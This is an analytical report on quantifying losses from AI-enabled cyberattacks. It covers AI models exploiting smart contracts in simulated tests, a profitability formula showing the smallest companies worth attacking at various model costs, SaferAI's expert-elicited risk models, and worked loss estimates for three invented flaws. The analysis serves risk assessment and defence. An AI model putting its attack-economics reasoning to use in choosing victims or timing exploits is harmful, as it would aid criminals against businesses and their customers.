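Because the models might have read about some of these thefts in training, the researchers looked separately at thefts that happened after the training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of the contracts involved, or 56%, for up to $4.6 million. Two flaws accounted for 92% of the money, which leaves an average of about $22,000 for each of the other 17. GPT-5 took $1.12 million from one of these two flaws and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, a difference that a test recording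 only success or failure would have missed. Opus 4.5 took more because it went after many more of the places where the flaw exposed money.

All of these thefts had already happened without the models. The $4.6 million therefore measures the models' capability, and adding it to an estimate of the extra harm from AI would count money that human thieves had already taken.

In the second experiment, the researchers looked for new flaws. From 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain over six months, they kept the 2,849 that met conditions including public source code, recent trades and at least $1,000 available for trading. None had a known flaw. In October 2025, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each examined every contract once, and both found two unknown flaws, with exploits worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476 in API fees, or $1.22 per contract.

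This leaves a profit of $218 before wages. Average revenue per contract was $1.30, and the average cost was $1.22. With only two flaws found, the profit could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number of flaws runs from 0.24 to 7.2, worth about $450 to $13,000.

Timing also mattered. Exploiting one of the flaws would have yielded about $2,500 when the models found it, but nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was at stake. A real attacker used the other flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the models found it.

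Costs have probably fallen since then. Across four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70%. If the cost of the whole search also fell by 70%, the same two finds would bring a profit of about $2,700.

Newer models also steal more in simulation. Mythos Preview took $35 million from 12 contracts. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that draws on 541 past thefts. On a set of 200, GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million at a cost of $2.39 per contract. That doesn't include the cost of finding the flaws, because the models were told the location and type of each one. On the average contract, GPT-5.4 made 43% of the real thief's profit and GPT-5.5 made 44%, but GPT-5.4 took only $25.3 million in total. The total depends mostly on whether a model succeeds with the few richest contracts.

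The real thefts were just as uneven. Thieves made a median of $49,000 and a mean of $2.1 million. The largest theft, $513 million, was almost half of the total. Owners could replace the code in at most 153 of the 541 contracts, so for most contracts u would stay at 1 for as long as they held money.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the economic impact of AI's broader cyber capabilities, since attacks on contracts and on other software require similar skills. The dollar figures don't apply to ordinary networks, though. Someone who breaks into a dental practice's network still has to find valuable files, avoid detection and persuade the owner to pay, while the owner can disconnect the server or restore a backup. A tester also can't copy a company and its staff exactly, as they can a contract and its balance. A contract's owners lose roughly what the thief gains,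 whereas WannaCry's victims lost far more than the attackers could have collected.

Even for cryptocurrency, the study covers only part of the risk. It left out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people.

### When an attack pays

A criminal who wants money will attack a target only if

p × G > k

where p is the probability of success, G is the attacker's payoff from a success, and k is the cost of an attempt. G is usually smaller than the victim's loss.

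In *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) estimate k for a complete attack. They work at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, but the views are their own. They assume an attack uses 100 million tokens, which would cost $5,000–$10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other leading models, and as little as $50–$100 with the cheapest ones.

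To find the smallest company worth attacking, we also need to estimate the attacker's payoff. Verizon reports that ransomware gangs' opening demand is typically about 1.3% of the victim's revenue and that 31% of ransomware cases end in a payment. If we assume that victims who pay meet the full demand and that 5% of attempts succeed (an invented rate), the expected income per attempt is 0.05 × 0.31 × 0.013, or about 0.02% of the victim's revenue.

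| Cost per attempt | Payoff needed per break-in | Smallest revenue worth attacking |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (Mythos Preview, upper estimate) | $200,000 | $50 million |
| $2,000 (other leading models, upper estimate) | $40,000 | $10 million |
| $168 (GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy) | $3,360 | $830,000 |
| $50 (cheapest models) | $1,000 | $250,000 |

A dental practice with revenue of $1 million is not worth attacking at $10,000 per attempt, but it is barely worth attacking at $168, since the expected income is about $200. The table overstates the attacker's profit in some ways. Victims often negotiate the demand down, and moving the money costs something. The last row also assumes that the cheapest models succeed as often as the best ones. If the cheapest models took over only one network in a thousand, an attacker would need $50,000 per break-in, more than with the $2,000 models.

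Passing this test doesn't guarantee an attack, because a gang that is short of staff will attack only the most profitable victims. Chauvin expects AI to ease this shortage of labour. He thinks AI that carries out intrusions by itself could raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people at least tenfold, but he gives no calculation.

Cheaper exploits can also make it profitable to attack software with few users. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) expresses the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. The paper points out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. If each user of the smaller program is worth $1 to the attacker and the exploit costs $20,000, the attacker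 loses $10,000. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, about what Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost, the attacker makes $8,000.

AI can also increase what attackers gain from each victim. Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from the energy company Enron. The models found about 600 passwords, twice as many as a conventional tool, and made fewer mistakes. They also found material suitable for blackmail, such as evidence of an affair. The search cost $60–$100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool, and prices have fallen since early 2025.

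If attackers expand to smaller victims, the mean loss per compromise, L, will probably fall while the total loss rises. Suppose attackers now compromise 1,000 companies a year at an average loss of $500,000, and AI adds 5,000 small ones at $50,000 each. The total rises from $500 million to $750 million, but L falls from $500,000 to $125,000. Multiplying the new number of victims by the old L would give $3 billion, four times the correct total.

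### When many victims are hit at once

Shared software and suppliers make losses correlated, meaning they tend to happen together. Suppose that 10,000 dental practices each have a 1% chance of a $30,000 loss this year, for an expected total of $3 million. If the break-ins are independent, about 100 practices will suffer one, and the total will almost certainly be between $2 million and $4 million. If all the practices instead depend on one hosting company, and the 1% is the chance that somebody breaks into it, the expected total is still $3 million, but there is a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of losing $300 million.

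Besides changing the spread of losses, correlation raises the expected loss if victims have to compete for help. Suppose that specialists can restore 200 practices a week and that each week of closure costs a practice $10,000. If 1,000 break-ins are spread evenly over the year, each practice is closed for a week and the total is $10 million. If all 1,000 happen on the same day, the last practices reopen after five weeks, the average closure is three weeks, and the total is $30 million. An L estimated from ordinary years would be too low for such an event.

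Eling describes a model of US losses from six extreme scenarios, which he and two co-authors published in 2023. It reduces the output of the sectors that an attack hits first, then calculates the effects on the industries that depend on them until they recover. An attack on hospitals would cost between $6.2 billion and $62.1 billion, depending largely on how quickly they recovered. The failure of a large cloud provider would cost only $0.54 billion to $1.26 billion, because the model assumes a relatively quick recovery. Even the highest figure is about 0.3% of US GDP, and Eling considers losses of this size insurable. But the scenarios have no probabilities, so they can't be used to calculate an expected loss.

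The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* puts the median cost of extreme incidents with multiple victims at $90 million and finds that compromises of suppliers caused the largest losses.

### Insurers' models and systemic risk

Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate how much they could lose in a bad year. These models simulate thousands of possible years, some with events that hit every customer of one supplier at once, and record how often claims exceed a given amount. The results depend on how often the modeller assumes these events happen. Weiss suggests actuaries revisit those assumptions after Mythos Preview, particularly for cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which have already been involved in near misses.

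CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, measures bad years by the loss ratio, which is claims as a percentage of premiums. In its report *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026), its models give a 25% chance that the ratio will be 10 percentage points higher than planned in a given year, a 10% chance that it will be 20 points higher, and a "low single-digits" chance that it will be 30 points higher. If an insurer planned for a ratio of 50%, a 20-point rise would mean paying 40% more in claims than expected.

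CyberCube published these figures just after the announcement of Mythos Preview, but they come from the models' existing settings. They show how much volatility the company had already allowed for, and it called the announcement a good reason to review them. Its catastrophe model has a "High" frequency mode for periods when attacks become easier, but CyberCube didn't publish results from it.

The US industry's loss ratio rose by 30 points in 2019, when ransomware spread rapidly. This doesn't prove the models wrong, because if the yearly chance of such a rise is 3%, there is a 26% chance of at least one in ten years. But it shows that a change in criminals' methods can increase losses before insurers can raise their prices, which they typically do once a year.

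Insurers and their suppliers have a commercial interest in this subject. CyberCube's article ends by calling cyber insurance more relevant than ever, and Verizon's study, written with an insurers' organisation, encourages companies to check whether they have enough cover. This is a reason to be cautious about their warnings, but less so about the claims data, because insurers that misjudge what they owe can go bankrupt.

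Aldasoro and colleagues expect the effect on systemic risk to depend on who gets the best models, who can afford to run them, and what attackers and defenders each stand to gain. They think the costs may favour attackers, because a defender has to protect every system all the time and an attacker needs only one way in. They don't estimate a loss for the financial system.

Aldasoro and colleagues also explain why companies may do too little about flaws in shared software. If a flaw would cost each of 100 banks $1 million and finding it costs $5 million, no single bank has a reason to pay for the search, even though together the banks would avoid $100 million in losses. The researchers therefore recommend that financial institutions and authorities coordinate their searches and share what they find.

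## Published models that link AI capability to expected loss

The most detailed published attempt to convert AI test scores into dollar losses comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates the annual cost of each with and without AI. Its models start from the number of attackers, rather than the number of vulnerable systems as in the six-factor formula, and make little use of data on exposed systems.

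### How the models work

Each model multiplies four factors:

Expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × loss per success

Murray and colleagues chose the scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, then dropping combinations that were unrealistic or nearly identical. They graded attackers using the research organisation RAND's scale, which runs from hobbyists (1) to the top-priority operations of leading states (5).

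| Scenario | Attacker grade | Starts from a software flaw | Expected loss with the best AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by phishing | 1 | No | Rises most |
| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | No | Rises |
| Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | 2 | No | Rises |
| Flooding a service with traffic | 3 | No | Rises |
| Ransomware against a small firm | 3 | Yes | Rises |
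| Ransomware against a large firm | 3 | Yes | Falls |
| Sabotage of a small power utility | 4 | Yes | Rises |
| Sabotage of a large power utility | 4 | Yes | Rises |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | 5 | Not specified | Falls |

The steps of each attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. In the models, an attack succeeds only if every step does. The estimate for each step assumes that the previous one worked, so the overall probability is the product of the steps' probabilities. This method leaves out partial successes. If a gang steals a firm's data but fails to encrypt its computers, the attack counts as a failure in the ransomware model, although the victim may still pay.

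The researchers estimated the baseline without AI from police figures, security companies' reports and past cases, and an expert reviewed each model. To estimate how AI would change each factor, they asked experts what value it would take if a given benchmark task were the hardest that an AI could solve. The tasks came from two benchmarks, Cybench (puzzles from hacking contests) and BountyBench (real flaws for which companies had paid rewards).

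Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached gave estimates for the small-firm ransomware scenario. Each had to give 50 estimates, covering five benchmark tasks for each of ten factors. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken months of scarce expert time, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

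A Bayesian network combines the estimates. It is a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which others, and each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities with arrows leading to it. Here the arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors, and from the factors to the loss. A program picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times (100,000 for the small-firm scenario), a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Because each repetition uses a single expert's ranges, an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very high totals, which averaging the experts' estimates first would hide.

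The models assume that every attacker in a scenario has unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't react to it. They therefore estimate how much a given level of AI capability could add to losses, and they would overstate next year's losses if safeguards or restricted releases kept the best AI systems away from criminals.

### What the models found

The best AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, and an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks raised them significantly further. Only four of the scenarios start from a software flaw, and losses rose in three of those. The largest increase was for phishing, so the seven-out-of-nine result is of little use for estimating the harm from vulnerability discovery in particular.

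The two decreases are weak evidence that AI hinders attackers. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled spies or slow them down, but their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. If a baseline range has a long upper tail, cutting off that tail lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same.

No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Among the attack steps, AI helped most with gaining access, running malicious programs and causing the final disruption. The two ransomware models showed no clear sign that AI would help gangs move from small firms to large ones.

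The human and simulated experts disagreed most about quantities that have no upper limit. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. As a result, the humans' estimate of the increase in total loss was much larger, in places more than ten times as large. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, which rest entirely on simulated experts, the estimated increases for those scenarios are too small.

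Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They think the comparisons between factors and scenarios are more useful, for example in deciding what to defend first.

### Ransomware against a small firm

The small-firm scenario is the only one with both human and simulated estimates, and its baseline is published in full. The victim has 75–250 employees and revenue of $10–50 million. The attackers are about ten people who use a larger gang's ransomware and get in through a flaw in an internet-facing program, usually a flaw that already has a patch.

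Murray and colleagues estimate the number of groups by starting from 700 affiliates of ransomware gangs. They assume that 200 of these are groups of about ten people, that 40% of those groups attack small firms, that 40% of the groups attacking small firms both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups doing both get in through a flaw. That gives about ten groups. The 40% assumed to both steal and encrypt data is especially uncertain, because the share of ransomware cases that involve data theft ranges from 30% to 96% across their sources. At 90%, there would be about 21 groups and the expected loss would double.

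The researchers estimate that an attack takes about five person-days on average, so six people working full time could make six attempts a week. They halve this to allow for delays, which gives about 150 attempts a year. Two other methods gave 350 and 400, and they settled on 200. The 350 is based on the number of successful attacks per person and assumes that 10% of attempts succeed. The finished model has a success rate of 6.4%, which would raise the 350 to about 550, above the 500 they treat as a high estimate.

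The 6.4% is the product of nine steps:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.064

The first three numbers are the chances of getting in, running malicious programs and gaining administrator rights. The rest cover exploring the network, spreading through it, collecting the data, staying in contact with the infected machines, copying the data out and encrypting the files. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million: $650,000 for recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, counting the 70% of victims who don't pay.

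Multiplying the four factors gives a baseline of $102 million a year. The table shows the same product calculated from the simulated experts' most likely values.

| | Without AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Loss per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
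| Expected annual loss | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

Murray and colleagues measure each factor's contribution by the logarithm of its increase, because the factors multiply. By this measure, the higher probability of success accounts for about 60% of the rise from the first column to the second.

These totals are very uncertain. In the full simulation with the best AI of late 2025, the central 90% of results runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, a factor of about 200. The most common result, $103 million, can't be compared with the $102 million baseline to estimate how much loss AI adds, because it is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, while the baseline is a product of best guesses.

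### Where the exposed systems are hidden

The 60% chance of getting in (plausible range 25% to 90%) applies only after a scan has found a vulnerable program at the firm. The number of reachable systems (N), the share with the risky setting (c) and the unpatched share (u) therefore belong to the earlier step of finding a target, which the model gives a probability of 100%. The 60% allows for what can still go wrong, such as a firewall that blocks the request or an exploit that works only some of the time.

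The 60% also has to account for mistakes in the scan. For Ni8mare, perhaps one in a thousand copies of n8n had the settings an attack needs, so attackers who relied on version numbers alone would almost never get in. The 60% is reasonable only if attackers test their targets first or choose flaws that work nearly everywhere. Murray and colleagues expect them to choose reliable flaws.

The model fixes the chance of finding a target at 100%, so its result would stay the same if every small firm patched twice as fast. The researchers chose this value because victims aren't scarce. There are tens of millions of small firms, and according to one of their sources, 10% of devices may still lack a patch four months after its release. The simplification is sensible for the baseline, in which ten groups together make only 2,000 attempts a year.

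It works less well for estimating the harm from newly discovered flaws. Roughly,

Attempts per year = the smaller of attackers' capacity and the number of usable targets

In the SaferAI model, capacity always limits the number of attacks. A newly found flaw gives busy gangs another way in but doesn't lead to more attacks, so even thousands of new flaws would not raise expected loss unless they also raised the success rate. The six-factor formula can err in the other direction, assigning more attacks to a flaw than the gangs have staff to carry out. For example, attacking the booking program's 2,000 servers still unpatched on day 30 would use up all the attempts the ten groups can make in a year.

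The amount of labour AI saves determines which limit applies. If AI cut the work per attempt from five person-days to one, the same groups could make five times as many attempts, and the supply of vulnerable firms might start to limit them. The simulated experts' forecasts had attempts rising by only about a quarter, even with the strongest AI. The reasons given were that more attacks bring more risk of arrest and need more infrastructure, and that people must still check the AI's work. The need for human checking looks weaker now that models can take over a simulated company network unaided.

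### Replacing guesses with measurements

Several of the expert estimates could give way to data of the kinds already described.

| Estimate in the model | Data that could replace or narrow it | Main gap in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target, 100% | Counts from test requests, matched to companies, with patching curves for each product | Few counts separate small firms from their hosting companies |
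| Getting in, 60% | Accuracy of scan results and surveys of settings | Surveys cover only a few flaws |
| Spreading inside the network, 65% | Cyber-range results | No active defenders in the published runs |
| Attempts per group, 200 | Records from decoys and incident responders | Failed attacks on real firms often go unrecorded |
| Loss per success, $0.8 million | Insurance claims by size of company | Published figures mix ransomware with milder incidents |

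The loss per success is probably the easiest to improve. The $650,000 recovery cost comes from a survey that asked companies about their most significant ransomware attack, which would tend to raise the average. Verizon's claims data imply a mean of about $150,000 for companies with revenue below $25 million. Using that figure would cut the baseline from $102 million to $19 million, which is probably too low because the claims include many incidents less serious than ransomware.

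The number of groups is the hardest to measure because criminals keep their membership secret. The researchers checked their result against total ransom payments. If every affiliate earned as much as the groups in the model, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. This check is some evidence that the baseline is roughly the right size, but it tests only the product of the factors, so it would miss two large errors that offset each other. It also covers only ransoms, which make up about a fifth of the modelled loss.

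No published model yet seems to combine an AI capability score with scan counts and patching curves to estimate loss. Faghani's 2026 queue model includes the patching backlog, but it uses assumed values and no benchmark scores.

### Setting risk thresholds with Bayesian networks

A month after SaferAI published its models, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley proposed using similar networks to decide when an AI model is too dangerous. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) begins with the limits that AI companies had set for themselves. Most depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant", and under most of them a model counts as safe until it crosses a line. The startup Magic was one of the few to use a number, setting its limit at a tenfold cut in the cost of finding new zero-days. OpenAI's draft framework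 had suggested a doubling of operators' productivity on key tasks, but the company later dropped this.

Jackson and colleagues also object that many companies compare a new model with AI that is already available. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, none looks unacceptable, however much the total risk has grown. SaferAI avoids this problem by using a baseline without AI.

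The main addition in the Berkeley proposal is a way to update the network as evidence arrives. An expert's estimate gets a weight, as if it came from a certain number of past observations, and real observations then count alongside it. Suppose an expert puts the chance of getting in at 60%, and we give this the weight of ten attempts. If researchers then record 200 real attempts, of which 40 succeed, the new estimate is

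(0.6 × 10 + 40) / (10 + 200) = 0.22

The expected loss in the ransomware baseline would fall from $102 million to about $37 million. This method could gradually replace the experts' guesses with scan and patch data. SaferAI's current network would need more work first, because it is built to calculate the overall chance of success and can't calculate how success at one step changes the odds at another.

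Jackson and colleagues illustrate their method with phishing and don't propose a specific threshold. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper to the SaferAI models, Murray and colleagues suggest that a threshold could take the form of a benchmark score above which we could be 90% confident that annual damage will exceed $1 billion. They point to aviation, where US regulators require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

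The ransomware results show how far AI risk estimates are from that standard. The estimated damage ranges from $9 million to $1.7 billion, so a regulator could not show with 90% confidence that it exceeds $1 billion, nor could a company show with 95% confidence that it stays below that amount. The decision would depend on who had the burden of proof. Better data on the most uncertain factors would help more than a more elaborate network.

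### After models overtook the benchmarks

SaferAI set its "best AI" level in October 2025 using scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The BountyBench score was probably already out of date, because the public results didn't include newer models. Models have since exceeded both scores, so the column for an AI that solves every task now fits the strongest models better than the "best AI" level does.

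That column was always the least certain, because the experts had to imagine an AI that didn't exist and the humans' estimates of quantities diverged more as the tasks got harder. It is also the top of the scale, so SaferAI's model gives the same expected loss for any AI that can solve every Cybench and BountyBench task. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra both can, the model doesn't distinguish between them, even though Astra always beat AISI's Zero Energy range and Sol never did. The companion paper recommends using only benchmarks on which the best models score well below the maximum, and Cybench and BountyBench may no longer meet that condition.

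The conversion from scores to abilities was also rough from the start. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which SaferAI's difficulty ranking placed 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. The researchers added these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks total no more than 113. Since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105, they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder tasks that the conversion left out. The experts were therefore estimating the effect of an AI with a different mix of skills from the real system.

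The baseline doesn't depend on the benchmarks, so it can still be used, as can the division into factors. The lower levels may still be useful for the weaker models that criminals can download and run without safeguards. For the strongest models, the researchers would need new estimates based on harder tests, such as cyber ranges. Human experts take up to a month of part-time work to produce these estimates for each scenario, and another model may come out in that time. Simulated experts are much faster, so they are worth improving further, even though their estimates have been low so far.

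### The objection of false precision

Even if every step of the method is sound, the results are open to doubt because they rest on guesses, which precise-looking numbers can make seem like measurements. Some of the experts' estimates have obvious problems. One expert gave the same answer for every task, from the easiest to the hardest. Another's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Experts whose guesses were far from the group's average should have given wider ranges, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged only 0.38.

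Small errors compound when probabilities are multiplied. If the probability of each of the nine steps in the ransomware attack were estimated 10% too high, the overall probability of success would come out at 1.1^9, or about 2.4, times its true value. That error is nearly as large as the whole effect of late-2025 AI in the table. On the other hand, the models probably understate the mean loss when a few attacks cause most of the damage, because Murray and colleagues asked for ranges around the average loss and acknowledge that experts find extreme events hard to judge.

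They reply that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, which words like "significant" don't. This is convincing for individual factors. A reader who thinks gangs get in 20% of the time instead of 60% can change that number and see the baseline fall to $34 million. The workshop also turned a vague dispute about AI and ransomware into specific ones, such as whether gangs lack skilled people or whether a newcomer's real difficulty is getting other criminals to trust them.

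Numerical predictions are also easier to disprove. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistent yearly figures show no change, the model needs revising. One such prediction, from the companion paper, is that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, the number of attacks combining theft with encryption per ransomware group should rise enough for security companies to notice. The researchers admit that it would be hard to tell which AI models had caused the rise, because models and attacks are changing at the same time.

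They also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates by falsifying 3 of the 12 probabilities in one model, along with the reasoning behind them, before sending it to an expert. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that the step probabilities are more than arbitrary guesses. However, the test used only one reviewer, and someone who can spot an altered figure may still be unable to tell whether the original was right to within a factor of two.

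The reply is less convincing for the totals. A figure like $260 million is easy to repeat without its range, and few people who hear it will check the nine probabilities behind it. Quoting the range of $9 million to $1.7 billion instead would avoid most of the false precision, but it would also show that the estimate is still too uncertain to settle many decisions.

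## A worked estimate for three kinds of flaw

The estimates below cover three invented flaws, in a remote-access appliance, an industrial controller and a web browser. All the inputs are illustrative. Some are close to measured values, but others are guesses, especially s, the share of vulnerable systems that attackers compromise.

| | Remote-access appliance | Industrial controller | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
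| N, reachable systems | 120,000 | 2,000 | 200 million |
| c, share with a usable configuration | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| u, share unpatched | 0.96 on day 1, 0.30 on day 30 | 0.95 | 1 until the update ships, then falls quickly |
| q, chance of a campaign | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| s, share compromised | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 per day |
| L, mean loss per compromise | $100,000 | $20 million | $1,000 |

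### A remote-access appliance

Companies put remote-access appliances at the edge of their networks so that staff can log in from elsewhere, usually through an encrypted connection called a virtual private network (VPN). Suppose a scan identifies 100,000 appliances of one model. If 90% of the matches are correct and the scan finds 75% of the real appliances, the estimated total, N, is 100,000 × 0.9 / 0.75, or 120,000. Suppose also that the flaw is in a feature that 30% of owners have switched on, which leaves 36,000 appliances. Assume that a tenth of owners never patch and that, among the rest, the number of unpatched appliances halves every 14 days.

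The loss then depends on when attackers get an exploit. Xiao and colleagues give two real delays for comparison. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in remote-access appliances, took about two weeks to appear, and WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch.

| Exploit ready | u | Appliances compromised | Loss if a campaign occurs | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.96 | 6,900 | $690 million | $34 million |
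| Day 14 (as for Citrix Bleed) | 0.55 | 4,000 | $400 million | $20 million |
| Day 30 | 0.30 | 2,200 | $220 million | $11 million |
| Day 59 (as for WannaCry) | 0.15 | 1,100 | $110 million | $5 million |

Someone who knew only that an AI model could exploit the flaw might multiply the 100,000 appliances in the scan by a loss of $100,000 each and get $10 billion. That is about 15 times the loss from a day-1 campaign and 290 times the expected loss. Exposure data account for only a small part of the gap. The corrected count, the configuration and the patching curve together cut the $10 billion by a factor of 2.9 on day 1 and 9 on day 30. The remaining factor of 100 comes from s and q, which depend heavily on what attackers do.

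The count is the best-supported input. In the Delft experiment, Shodan's vulnerability tags had 86% precision and 75% recall, but recognising a product is easier than tagging a flaw. For two of the four flaws where Shodan missed a vulnerable copy, Huang and colleagues found that it had identified the software version correctly but had not attached the tag. If recall for products is 90%, N is 100,000 instead of 120,000.

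Real flaws can affect more appliances than in this example. ITPro's *Over 133,000 Fortinet appliances are still vulnerable to a critical flaw* (2024) gives a Shadowserver count from about a month after disclosure. In the example, about 36,000 appliances are still unpatched on day 30, including those with the risky feature switched off.

The value of c could easily be too high. For a SonicWall flaw that required access to an appliance's internal interface, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Censys found nearly 3,700 exposed appliances, while Shadowserver found about 180 that were exposed and potentially vulnerable. The second count is about 5% of the first, although the scanners may also differ in how many appliances they find and how they treat patched ones. With c at 0.05, the day-1 campaign would cost $115 million.

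The patching curve is probably too optimistic. Its 14-day half-life and 10% unpatched tail are similar to those in the Qualys data, but those data start when CISA lists a flaw. Abbasi reports that owners had patched only 12% of the affected machines before the listing. If CISA listed this flaw ten days after the patch, u would be about 0.88 on day 10, but the curve gives 0.65. The data may also be out of date, because they predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026).

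One F5 flaw in the Qualys data had a half-life of 231 days. With that half-life, an exploit on day 1 would cause only 8% more loss than one on day 30, instead of three times as much.

The 10% tail, 12,000 appliances that nobody ever patches, is at least plausible. In January 2026, the Shadowserver Foundation (2026) still found more than 10,000 Fortinet firewalls without the patch for a flaw published five and a half years earlier.

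The q of 0.05 is between three and four times VulnCheck's average exploitation rate. Attackers' interest in these appliances could justify a higher value. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reports that 73% of the insurer At-Bay's ransomware claims with a known entry point began with a compromised VPN. But some of those intruders will have used stolen passwords, so the 73% can't be used directly to set q.

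No one has published a measurement of s. It would be 0.2 if attackers tried a third of the vulnerable appliances and got into 60% of those, the success rate SaferAI estimates.

L can be checked against insurance claims. At-Bay's average ransomware claim was $508,000. If one compromise in five ends in a ransomware attack of that size and the others cost almost nothing, L is about $102,000. *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report*, from the insurer Coalition, gives a lower average of $302,000 for attacks that both stole and encrypted data, which would make L about $60,000 under the same assumptions.

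L also depends on the size of the victims. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) puts the insurer Chubb's average claim in 2025 at about $142,000 for small and medium-sized firms and $759,000 for the middle market, so an appliance sold mainly to larger companies would need a higher L.

These figures also show a problem with the day-1 estimate. If a fifth of 6,900 compromises end in ransomware, one flaw leads to about 1,400 ransomware attacks. The ten groups in SaferAI's small-firm baseline together carry out about 130 successful attacks a year. The estimate therefore holds only if many more gangs join in or AI does much of the attackers' work. Otherwise, most of the compromised appliances will never lead to a large loss, and L should be lower.

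### An industrial controller

The controller is much rarer. Scans find 2,000 reachable copies, half of them configured so that the flaw is usable, and 95% of those are still unpatched when attackers have an exploit. If attackers launch a campaign, they get into a tenth of the remaining 950, or 95 sites. At $20 million each, the loss is $1.9 billion, and the expected loss is $95 million.

That is nearly three times the expected loss for the remote-access appliance on day 1, even though it involves one-sixtieth as many systems. A faster exploit would make almost no difference, because u is already 0.95 and cannot exceed 1.

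The number of compromised sites is close to the 100 or more US water systems that attackers targeted in July 2026, although those attacks didn't necessarily use a software flaw. The $20 million is much less certain, because there is no set of insurance claims for sabotaged controllers as there is for ransomware. Assuming a typical break-in costs $200,000 for engineers' visits and a few days of manual operation, L reaches $20 million only if about one break-in in twenty causes a $400 million disaster. Without disasters, the expected loss would be just under $1 million.

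So nearly all of the $95 million comes from rare disasters. To improve this estimate, researchers would need to study what an intruder could physically damage at a typical site and how often operators could prevent that damage by switching to manual control. A more accurate count of controllers would help much less.

### A browser

Scans miss browsers, so N and u have to come from the vendor's records of update checks. Suppose 200 million copies check in. Three days after an update ships, 105 million still have the old version, and two months later 10 million do. The last count gives an f of 10 / 200, or 0.05. After three days, 52.5% of copies are unpatched, which is the permanent 5% plus half of the other 95%, so h is three days.

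Telemetry doesn't count copies that can't reach the update server, and those copies don't get the patch either. If there are 10 million of them, f is 20 / 210, or 9.5%. An attacker with an exploit on day 30 would then find about 20 million unpatched copies instead of 10 million.

A browser attack reaches people gradually, as they visit a malicious page, so the estimate uses average days exposed instead of u on a single day. Suppose that the fix is visible in the public code 18 days before the update ships, as with the Firefox patches once Mythos Preview had written its exploits, and that the campaign continues for 60 days afterwards:

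Days exposed = 18 + 60 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 3 / ln 2 ≈ 25

If the attackers' complete exploit works on 60% of copies and compromises one exposed copy in 100,000 each day, they get into about 30,000 computers. At $1,000 per computer, the harm is $30 million, or $1.5 million after multiplying by q.

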